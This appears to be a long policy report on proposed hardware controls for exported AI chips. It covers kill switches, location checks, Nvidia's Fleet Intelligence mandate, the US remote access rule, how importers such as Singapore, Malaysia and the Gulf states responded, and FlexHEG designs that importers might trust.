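It is unclear whether "connect" means that an unlicensed chip could not join a network or could not start at all. Without a network, the chip might still do small jobs on its own but would be useless for training a large model, which takes thousands of chips working together. If it could not start, it would be worthless. Foster has not published a text that settles this or shows who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether an owner could appeal against a refusal.

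The plan is one congressman's intention and may never reach a vote, but it still gives importers a reason to worry about the milder bill. Location checks require a secret key in each chip, a list of owners and regular contact with a trusted server, all of which a licensing system would also need. Once these were in place, adding licensing would take less work. The chip would still need circuits or firmware that stopped it from working without permission, and a buyer's engineers could look for those.

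### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company wrote that its processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres, so an attacker who gained control of a built-in switch could do damage far beyond the chips that a regulator had in mind. Good security relies on several layers of protection so that no one failure brings down the whole system, whereas a switch controlled by one authority creates a single point of failure.

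NVIDIA pointed to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. Governments and manufacturers hurried to fix those accidental weaknesses, and NVIDIA argued that it would be perverse to add one on purpose.

Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device whose keys the government could obtain from escrow. The example fits Nvidia's argument less well than the company suggested. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could keep the strong encryption but shut out the government by forging the data that investigators needed to identify the right key. The forgery was possible because a checksum with only 65,536 possible values protected that data. This flaw did not let criminals listen to other people's calls, but it showed that the people a control targets may be the first to defeat it.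 The store of escrowed keys was closer to Nvidia's worry, since a thief who obtained it could have decrypted many people's conversations.

How much damage an attacker could do depends on how the control works. If chips shut down when they receive a signed order, anyone who stole the signing key could turn off every connected chip. If chips instead need licences that expire, a thief with the key could issue new licences and keep smuggled chips running. That would embarrass the exporter but not harm other owners, whose chips would stop only if an attacker blocked renewals until their licences ran out. Longer licences give the licensing authority more time to recover from such an attack, so a licence can be less dangerous than a shutdown command. But a licensing system is still a single point of failure, and Nvidia's objection applies to it in full.

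The objection is much weaker against location checks. An attacker who took over the servers might learn where chips were, or make honest owners fail their checks, but could not stop the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that chips already send out temperature and power readings, so adding a location check to the same data is a small change. It still carries some risk, since any new software may contain a flaw and a sensitive data centre may send no readings to outsiders at all. Such a data centre could choose inspection instead, which adds nothing to the chip for an attacker to exploit.

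Usage reports are harder to judge. They cannot disable a chip, but a central store of readings from many companies would be a valuable target for attackers. Nvidia says monitoring is acceptable if the user knows about it and consents. By that standard, the company would object to secret reporting but not to Fleet Intelligence as it first offered it. Compulsory reporting falls somewhere between the two.

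Nvidia's point about medical scanners and radar is a weak objection to the present bill, because the June amendment covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's signing key is already a possible point of failure. Its chips accept only firmware signed with that key, so a thief who had it could disguise harmful firmware as an official update. Owners can protect themselves by delaying updates until they have tested them, but they could not safely delay a licence renewal, because the chip would stop while they waited.

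## Have chip importers accepted controls so far?

Importers have mostly accepted checks on where American AI chips are and who uses them, but few had much choice. Nvidia is requiring foreign neoclouds to run its tracking software, Singapore and Malaysia have offered to help Washington enforce its export rules, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed to security conditions in exchange for chips. None of them has had to decide whether to buy a chip with a built-in kill switch, because Nvidia says it does not make one.

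### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 is the most direct test so far, because it makes a governance feature compulsory for a whole class of customers. Nvidia's press release applies the requirement to "non-US Neocloud providers", which rent out chips, so it does not cover a university, carmaker or defence ministry that runs chips only for its own use. American neoclouds such as CoreWeave also appear to be exempt, though Nvidia did not say how it would treat their data centres abroad. Neoclouds in allied countries are not exempt, so Amsterdam-based Nebius faces the same requirement as a start-up in Kuala Lumpur. In the same release, however, Nvidia also supports "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in allied countries.

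The identity and location records are meant for BIS audits. Nvidia hosts the service but did not say whether it or the customer would hand over the records. It also did not say whether a neocloud could withhold readings of how busy its chips are, which reflect its customers' work as well as its own.

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and named no penalty for refusing, though it could decline to sell more chips to a neocloud that refuses. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia already asks neoclouds who their customers are and how much computing each one needs before it allocates chips. It can also reportedly take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published these terms. If the report is right, the company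 hardly needs a formal penalty, because it decides which neoclouds get scarce chips first. It has not threatened to disable chips that a customer is already using.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips while it was still mostly optional, which is some evidence that customers accepted it voluntarily. But Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, and many of Fleet Intelligence's users probably wanted help running their machines more than a way to prove their honesty to the US government.

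Pressure from Washington explains the timing of Nvidia's export compliance overhaul better than customer demand does. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was about to face questions in Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. She cites Bloomberg's description of the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

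### The earlier programme in Southeast Asia

Nvidia had started with a milder condition in Southeast Asia. By early November, it required cloud firms there to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. Smuggling networks in the region were moving restricted chips to China, and registration gave Nvidia another way to see where its products were. A firm that refused could not become an official partner but could presumably still buy chips.

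Nvidia also told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Some distributors later went further, telling neoclouds that they would supply no Nvidia chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report that Faisal cites.

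This history gives buyers a reason to doubt that a mild control will stay mild. Fleet Intelligence was optional in December 2025. Eleven months later it was a condition of partner status in one region, and within another four weeks Nvidia had announced that it would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds everywhere. No one has shown that the software gained new power over the chips in that time, but customers became less free to do without it.

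### The remote access rule

A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in a Malaysian data centre. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted such rentals with a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

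The first part of the rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million. This is the same kind of score that the H20 was designed around. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them:

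12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre with 10,000 H100s could therefore rent less than 8 per cent of them to Chinese companies without a licence. Nvidia's 49 per cent cap, reported about two weeks earlier, would have allowed 4,900. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because the rule counts the combined computing power of data centres that share work over a network. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers.

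The second part covers five countries where American officials see a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Anyone sending advanced chips there now needs a licence, whoever the final users are. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. So an American cloud company can get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for Washington's approval.

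The rule also covers chips that foreign companies already own. If a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese firms, even years after buying the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. A data centre that was doing so before the rule appeared has until 17 February 2027 to get one, or it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about the legality of these older arrangements contestable, so a few operators may fight them. But an operator that hopes to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply even if it would win in court. This gives Washington considerable power over how a chip is used after the sale without building any control into the chip.

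Within a week, Nvidia reportedly had Dell, Supermicro and other server makers suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Faisal, citing the Financial Times, describes this as a pause while Nvidia worked out how to comply. Buyers in those countries kept the chips they had but could not count on getting more.

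### Singapore and Malaysia offer to help

Singapore responded by offering to co-operate and asking for continued supply. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then said Singapore could help the United States check how companies there used AI chips, and would act firmly against any that used the country to evade export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for trusted access (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

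Wong's offer went further than a location check, since it concerned how companies use the chips. But Singapore would be helping with the checks on its own territory, under its own laws. That is easier for a government to accept than a chip function that reports to a foreign company or agency without the government's involvement.

Malaysia mainly complained that it did not know what Washington wanted. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked for clarification of the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially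 communicated its requirements. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for affected companies.

On 1 December Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper customer records, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He told parliament that Malaysia needed the records to prevent illegal re-exports to China, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported. In July 2025 Malaysia had already begun requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country.

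Johari's request suggests that Malaysia objects less to others collecting information about chips than to being left out. An American company and an American agency may soon know more than the Malaysian government about the chips in Malaysian data centres, while Washington expects that government to stop the smuggling.

Both countries were negotiating under threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. Both may also have their own reasons to stop smuggling, which damages a trading country's reputation. But their offers do not show what they would have accepted if they had been free to refuse. Singapore's ministers also spoke almost two weeks before Nvidia announced its requirement,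 so they were not judging Fleet Intelligence.

### The bargains with the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had more to offer in return for chips, and they got more than most importers. In May 2025 the White House announced an AI partnership with the UAE. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home. The main project was a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres.

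In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not set out what an inspector could see or what would happen after a violation, so outsiders cannot judge how intrusive the conditions are.

G42 had made another concession before the 2025 agreements. In December 2023, its chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The phase-out reduced the UAE's freedom to change suppliers, which would be its best protection if Washington later tightened the terms.

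Letting American companies operate data centres is the closest any of these importers has come to accepting a US power to disable chips. The operator can stop a customer's service without any special function in the chip, and the US government can order the operator to do so, as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. The Emirati authorities could in principle seize the building and try to run the machines themselves, but they would need their own software and staff, and probably could not get more chips.

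The UAE's position has since improved. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove the country from D:3 and D:4, two groups that face tighter export restrictions. The change also made it easier for the US to support the UAE's drone programmes. The November rule restored chip licence requirements for countries in group D:4. Because the UAE was due to leave that group, it may now have easier access to chips on paper than Singapore. The bureau gave military reasons for the change, including the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for the American operation Epic Fury, so the change does not prove that accepting chip checks earns a country better treatment.

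### Europe and India

European governments have objected to limits on chip supply while accepting that security conditions may come with it. In January 2025, two European commissioners criticised the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to some EU countries but not others. The United States never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports once those requirements were in place.

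In the statement, a group of states agreed to the requirements in principle, and the EU would write them into its own rules. The EU did not agree to a mechanism inside the chips. The statement was also part of a deal to limit American tariffs, so the Europeans were again bargaining under pressure.

Europe's plans for sovereign computing do little to change this dependence in the near term. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it wanted up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, partly to strengthen Europe's strategic autonomy. No European company makes comparable chips at that scale, so most of them would probably be American. A European government could decide who uses such a site, but it would still rely on American companies for replacements and updates. India is in a similar position. In 2025, most of the chips in its government's subsidised computing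 pool for researchers and start-ups came from Nvidia.

Nvidia's traceability requirement was less than a week old in early December, so European neoclouds had barely had time to accept or refuse it. *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026), in the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique, presented it as a measure against evasion of American export rules. European opinion will become clearer when a neocloud there has to decide whether to sign the new terms, or when one of its customers asks who can see the data.

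### Consent without another supplier

The most candid acceptance of Fleet Intelligence came from International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells in Asia and has its regional hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, the company's vice president of global sales, said that if promising to use the software would help win approval for chips, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He also worried that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", and said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance.

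Rudometkin was describing a trade in which his company would accept monitoring in return for chips. It might see no point in the monitoring if approvals remained slow. Neither the BIS rule nor Nvidia's announcement offers faster licences to firms that run Fleet Intelligence. If these firms wait as long as everyone else, they lose their main commercial reason to welcome the software.

Private firms also have less to lose from this kind of check than states do. A neocloud rents its machines to outsiders and already depends on Nvidia for chips, software and sometimes finance, so telling Nvidia which building the chips are in adds little risk. A defence ministry might consider the same information secret, and Nvidia has not asked ministries that run their own chips to provide it. The behaviour of neoclouds is therefore weak evidence of what a government would allow in computers it uses for intelligence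 or weapons research.

It is even weaker evidence that buyers would accept a kill switch. A neocloud whose monitoring fails can keep serving its customers while it resolves the problem with Nvidia, but it couldn't do so if its chips stopped working. Nvidia's November requirement covers only reporting, which is consistent with the company's earlier opposition to kill switches.

China, the importer with the most developed alternative to Nvidia's chips, has kept most of them out. This suggests that importers accept controls largely because they lack another supplier, though Beijing's wish to help its own chipmakers explains much of China's policy.

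### Will buyers turn to other suppliers?

The chip industry has long warned that strict American rules will drive customers away. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule could cede strategic markets to competitors. The same argument applies to mandatory chip controls, since a buyer that dislikes tracking would have reason to prefer a supplier that does not require it.

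Financial evidence from November 2026 shows that export rules can be expensive, but not that customers are defecting. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the remote access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year by between $44 billion and $62 billion, Faisal reports. Owners offered for resale thousands of Nvidia B300 chips bought for data centres with Chinese tenants. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month, to $7.19. From 13 November to the end of the month, shares in Nebius fell by 26.7 per cent and shares in CoreWeave by 19.9 per cent.

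These losses come from shutting out Chinese tenants. The second-hand B300s will presumably go to other users of Nvidia's chips, and the lower rental price may even attract some. Evidence for the industry's warning about mandates would be a neocloud or government buying from another supplier and giving tracking as a reason. Fleet Intelligence has not been compulsory long enough for a useful record of such decisions to exist.

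Washington has also made the main Chinese alternative risky to buy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day. Backing away from Huawei's chips after such a warning does not necessarily mean that a government trusts American ones.

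Demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, according to Faisal, so the company can impose conditions that customers might reject in a weaker market. Buyers could refuse more easily if Huawei could export large numbers of competitive chips, or if other American chipmakers sold theirs without tracking. The Chip Security Act would remove the second option by applying to every American maker of advanced data-centre chips. Buyers who wanted to avoid tracking would then mainly have to turn to non-American suppliers, including those in their own countries.

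## Could a chip control be designed that importers would trust?

Engineers could probably design a control that reports on a chip and that many importers would trust. Importers would be much less likely to accept a control that can also shut the chip down. They would want a say in its use, which might prevent the exporter from shutting down chips when it most wanted to. The designs meant to satisfy both sides are still mostly proposals.

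### The importer's choice

An importer should accept a chip with a control in it if

advantage > added chance of hostile use × loss + cost of checking

The advantage is how much more the chip is worth to the importer than the best alternative, which might be an older chip without the control, a Chinese chip or rented computing. Hostile use means using the control against a lawful owner, for example by shutting down a data centre during a trade dispute. The loss is the damage that would do to the importer. The cost of checking covers the engineers and laboratories that look for hidden functions.

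In an example with invented figures, a national AI company is considering American chips with a built-in off-switch. The chips are worth $300 million more to it than the best alternative, a hostile shutdown would cost it $2 billion, and checking costs nothing. The company should buy the chips if it thinks they add less than a 15 per cent chance of such a shutdown, because $300 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.15. A fallback that cut the loss to $800 million, such as a second data centre with other chips, would raise the limit to 37.5 per cent. If the fallback cost $100 million, the chips' advantage would fall to $200 million, but the limit would still be 25 per cent.

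Spending $40 million on inspections would lower the original limit from 15 to 13 per cent, so the inspections would be worthwhile only if they reduced the chance of a shutdown by more than two percentage points.

The company should count only the chance of loss that the off-switch adds, because the exporter can already hurt it by withholding updates, repairs and replacement parts. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance that Washington would cause the same $2 billion loss by those means, and the off-switch raised this to 14 per cent. The off-switch would add four percentage points, or an expected loss of $80 million. In practice a chip without updates keeps running for a long time, so the company should also count the extra damage from a sudden stop. If its best alternative is a Chinese chip, it should compare all of Washington's leverage with Beijing's.

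No government can estimate the chance of a hostile act by a future American administration to within a few percentage points. The condition still shows what a design has to change and why buyers differ. A defence ministry that would lose the equivalent of $100 billion if its computers failed in a war could accept a risk of at most 0.3 per cent for the same $300 million advantage, and no inspection could establish that the risk was that low.

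### Controls that can report but not disable

Removing the power to disable a chip reduces how much the company could lose from misuse. If the exporter misused a reporting function, the company might have its workload exposed to a rival or lose future sales over a false accusation. If that would cost the company $200 million, it should accept the chips even if it was certain of misuse, since they are worth $300 million to it.

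An importer would still have to trust that a chip control only reports information, and that no later update will add an off-switch. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a small, inspectable processor to each AI chip. They think the best way to stop this device from forcing its owner to reveal information is probably to use it only for verification, with no mechanism for forced updates. The owner could then refuse to answer a question and the chip would keep running, though the exporter might stop selling to that owner. A chip could also estimate its position from timed signals and report only that it was in a permitted area.

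The control could also sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a facility that checks it without exposing its contents. The owner cannot substitute other data, because its hash would not match.

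Their design uses passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre, so neither side needs to trust the other's processor. A separate gateway removes hidden messages, such as information encoded in the timing of the data. An importer would have good reason to prefer this arrangement to a function inside the chip, because a faulty or hostile gateway might cut the data centre's outside connection but the chips behind it would keep working. The owner would still have to let inspectors confirm that there were no untapped wires.

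### Designs and firmware that anyone can read

Publishing a control's design lowers the chance that it contains a hidden function, because the importer's engineers can look for one, though the importer would have to pay for their work. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole AI chip, but publishing the design of a separate control processor might be enough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that such a processor can be smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and that its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan could serve as a starting point.

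Engineers who read a published design may still miss a deliberate weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. It suggests that states that distrust each other design the control together and justify every choice to one another, since a weakness is harder to slip in when someone has to explain why each choice is better than the alternatives. The control's tamper-resistant casing may need this joint work most, because engineers can check finished software and circuits more easily than physical defences. But makers of such casings usually keep their methods secret, because an attacker who knows how a sensor works can look for a way around it.

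The importer must also trust that the factory followed the published design and that the chips run the published firmware. British inspectors spent years trying to match Huawei's code to its products, even with the company's help.

### Inspection by the buyer or a neutral body

Inspecting finished devices also lowers the chance of a hidden function, but it costs more than reading the design. *International Security Applications* suggests testing about one finished device in 1,000, which would include taking detailed images of some chips' circuits and comparing them with the design. The chance of picking at least one altered device would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1,000) if a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, but under 10 per cent if it had altered only 100.

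Those odds are poor for catching a few altered chips, which might be enough to steal a valuable AI model, but better for catching a kill switch, because an exporter would have to alter a large share of a data centre's chips to cripple it. Suppose the invented company bought 10,000 chips and someone had altered a quarter of them. If it sent a laboratory ten chips chosen at random after delivery, the chance of including an altered one would be about 94 per cent. At $40,000 a chip, destroying the sample would cost only $400,000, plus the laboratory's fee. The laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration, and testing more chips would not help if it didn't know what to look for.

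A neutral body could watch the factory as well. The same proposal would put inspectors from each major bloc in the plant and assign finished chips to testers and customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct a bad batch to one country. The importer would then have to trust the inspectors to be honest and the factory to let them in, and would also have to inspect any firmware loaded after the chips left the plant.

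### Keys that no state can use alone

Splitting a signing key among several states can lower the chance of hostile use, but a badly chosen rule would raise it. Suppose a chip needs a licence that expires, and the United States and two other countries each hold a key. Each country independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to renew the licence. These figures are again invented.

| Signatures needed to renew | Who can stop the chips | Chance of a shutdown |
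|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one country | 27.1 per cent |
| Any two | Two countries together | 2.8 per cent |
| Any one | Only all three together | 0.1 per cent |

If renewing the licence required all three signatures, each of the three countries would have a kill switch, and the chance of a shutdown would exceed the company's 15 per cent limit. *International Security Applications* recommends letting any one of several major states issue a licence, so that a buyer's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by contrast, raises the possibility of requiring several independent bodies to agree before a chip may run. That would be a sensible way to stop dangerous computing, but an importer should be wary of it, because any one of those bodies could block its chips.

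The importer still has to trust that the countries would decide independently. If the other two always followed Washington, the chance of a shutdown would be 10 per cent under all three rules.

Requiring more signatures to change a chip's rules protects the importer, since each additional country can block a harmful change. Petrie and Aarne describe a processor that accepts an update only if a set number of approved parties have signed it. But if old rules expire, as they might every three months, a country can threaten to stop everyone's chips from working by refusing to sign new ones. To avoid this, *International Security Applications* suggests letting a majority of the signatories extend the old rules. With only three signatories, two could still act together against the third.

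### Rules fixed at the sale

An importer worries less about a future American government if that government cannot change the chip's rules after the sale. The simplest way to prevent such changes is to let owners decline updates, so they install only those that help them. This lowers the chance of hostile use, but neither side could force a repair if someone found a flaw in the original rules.

A permanent minimum level of service would reduce the loss instead. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. If a licence expired, chips could still work in small groups or run models that the authorities had already approved. A company running only an approved chatbot might hardly notice, but one training a new model would have to stop. For the invented company, such a guarantee could cut the loss from $2 billion to $800 million, as a second data centre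 could.

The minimum is hard to choose because a higher one gives the owner more protection but also lets a smuggler do more with a stolen chip. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that early devices could enforce a general promise never to add a kill switch. Programmers would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect one in any future update, and the firmware that enforced the definition would have to be correct from the start because nobody could change it.

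### How a FlexHEG would work

The most detailed attempt to combine these ideas is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a concept conceived by the AI researcher David Dalrymple. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set the goal of a device that could be inspected and could resist tampering by states. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, commissioned the three longer reports that followed in April 2025.

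The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a casing together with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, so it can record what the chip does. Suppose a company wants to prove that it used fewer than 10^25 operations to train a model on three chips. Their guarantee processors record 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations and send one another the figures in encrypted, signed receipts. One processor adds them up and signs a statement that the total was under 10^25. The regulator can check the signature but does not learn the exact total or anything about the model.

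The casing keeps the owner from forging that statement. If its sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret key and can no longer sign anything. It may also destroy the AI chip, for instance with a surge of electricity from a capacitor or by igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface. Because this resembles a kill switch, the design keeps the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. An importer would want to check this separation first, and would also want to know how often the sensors give false alarms.

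A FlexHEG can be designed only to issue statements. Alternatively, its guarantee processor can enforce rules by blocking a forbidden computation, or require a licence. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner who controls the chip's connections can block any command to stop.

Dalrymple originally wanted much more privacy. The chip would apply rules that many states had agreed on, without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. In *flexHEG*, a talk from February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) still made the owner's trust a defining requirement. But the first of the April reports, which Dalrymple helped to write, concluded that early devices probably could not meet the full vision. A chip cannot detect whether its owner is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. The casings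 would also be imperfect, so somebody would have to inspect them, which would require a register of owners and locations.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best casings available today. An importing government that can open the casing and remove the control has little to fear from it, so this is a bigger problem for the exporter, who then has little reason to rely on the control. Seals and cameras, like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, would at least make it hard to open thousands of devices without anyone noticing.

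The published prototypes test only parts of the idea. One takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, which could help show what kind of work the chip is doing. In another, engineers used existing security features to test an AI model while hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Neither is a sealed device that two governments that distrust each other have examined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEGs as conceptual in June 2025, and Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built a demonstration device when they published their design a year later. They expect building one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

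A complete FlexHEG would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started work until chips with the device had replaced those without it in advanced AI development. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the replacement would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the device to existing equipment might take two to four years if it proved easy to fit. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, because hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Once importers have more suppliers, the controlled chip offers them less of an advantage, and they will accept less risk to buy it.

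### Could rival states trust the same device?

Rival states would expect each other to cheat on a large scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore combines six layers of verification, so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses. Its proposals include ways to check large numbers of chips for hardware backdoors and to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

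Two blocs that cannot agree on one trusted processor might each make their own. *International Security Applications* describes a device in which both processors do the same calculation and the chip works only if their answers match. This would prevent either bloc from forging a report, but it would also give each a kill switch, because either could stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne note the risk of sabotage and suggest using three processors that decide by majority vote. The third would have to come from one of the few manufacturers that both blocs considered independent.

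Enemies have accepted intrusive checks in arms control. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, at short notice. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build a warhead, much as a FlexHEG is supposed to confirm a total without revealing the details.

The comparison has limits. Russia and America each inspected weapons that the other had built for itself, whereas an importer would be looking for hidden features in a product designed by the exporter's companies. A hidden circuit is also harder to find than a missile. And the treaty bound both sides equally, while the checks in the Chip Security Act would apply only to chips outside the United States. Even with equal obligations, the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended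 its participation in the treaty in 2023.

*International Security Applications* uses a simple model to show when two rivals would keep an agreement to restrain AI. It gives the agreement a value of 1 and assumes that losing the race, or a catastrophe, is worth 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should keep the agreement unless cheating would give it more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed value of winning, and falls to about 56 per cent if that value is 2.

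The model helps explain why China and the United States might one day accept checks on each other. It applies less well to a company in Malaysia or Germany that wants to buy chips, because the company is not in a race with the United States and gets no American restraint in return for accepting the control.

### If the exporter designs the silicon

An importer who can inspect the guarantee processor still can't necessarily inspect the AI chip beside it. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, some of which can access every part of the chip. An importer could approve every line of the control's published code and still miss an off-switch elsewhere in the AI chip.

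This objection is correct, but it applies equally to an ordinary Nvidia chip. An importer that already buys those has accepted that risk, so only the extra risk from the control should affect its decision. The control could add risk, for example if regular messages to an approved server made it easier to disguise a secret one. The control could also reduce the risk if the importer or a neutral company made the guarantee processor, since a hidden off-switch would then have to receive its trigger through a component that the exporter did not control. This arrangement would not help against a switch with a built-in timer, or one that responded to a pattern in ordinary data.

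Mixing suppliers this way would need Nvidia's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising component for outsiders to replace is the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards with Nvidia's chips, so the idea is practical for a customer that Nvidia wants to keep. A small importer would have less bargaining power.

### When the exporter wants to act alone

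Split keys could also delay urgent enforcement. Suppose thieves take 1,000 chips from a warehouse and any one of three countries can renew their licences. Washington would have to persuade the other two to refuse, and a delay by either government could keep the chips running.

A scheme could treat theft separately from disputed cases. If the lawful owner reported its chips stolen, that could be enough to stop their renewal, since the owner would want them disabled. In disputed cases, the exporter might be able to suspend a chip for a week without the other key holders' consent. The chip would then restart unless they agreed to keep it off. If a week's stoppage cost the invented company $40 million, it could tolerate several over the life of its chips. The rules would need to limit repeated suspensions, because the exporter could otherwise keep a chip off for a year by suspending it every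 week.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the exporter distrusts the importing government. If Washington feared that a ministry would use civilian chips to design weapons, a control that the ministry could veto would not stop it. Reports could still give Washington a reason to halt further sales, but they would not stop the ministry from using the chips it already had.

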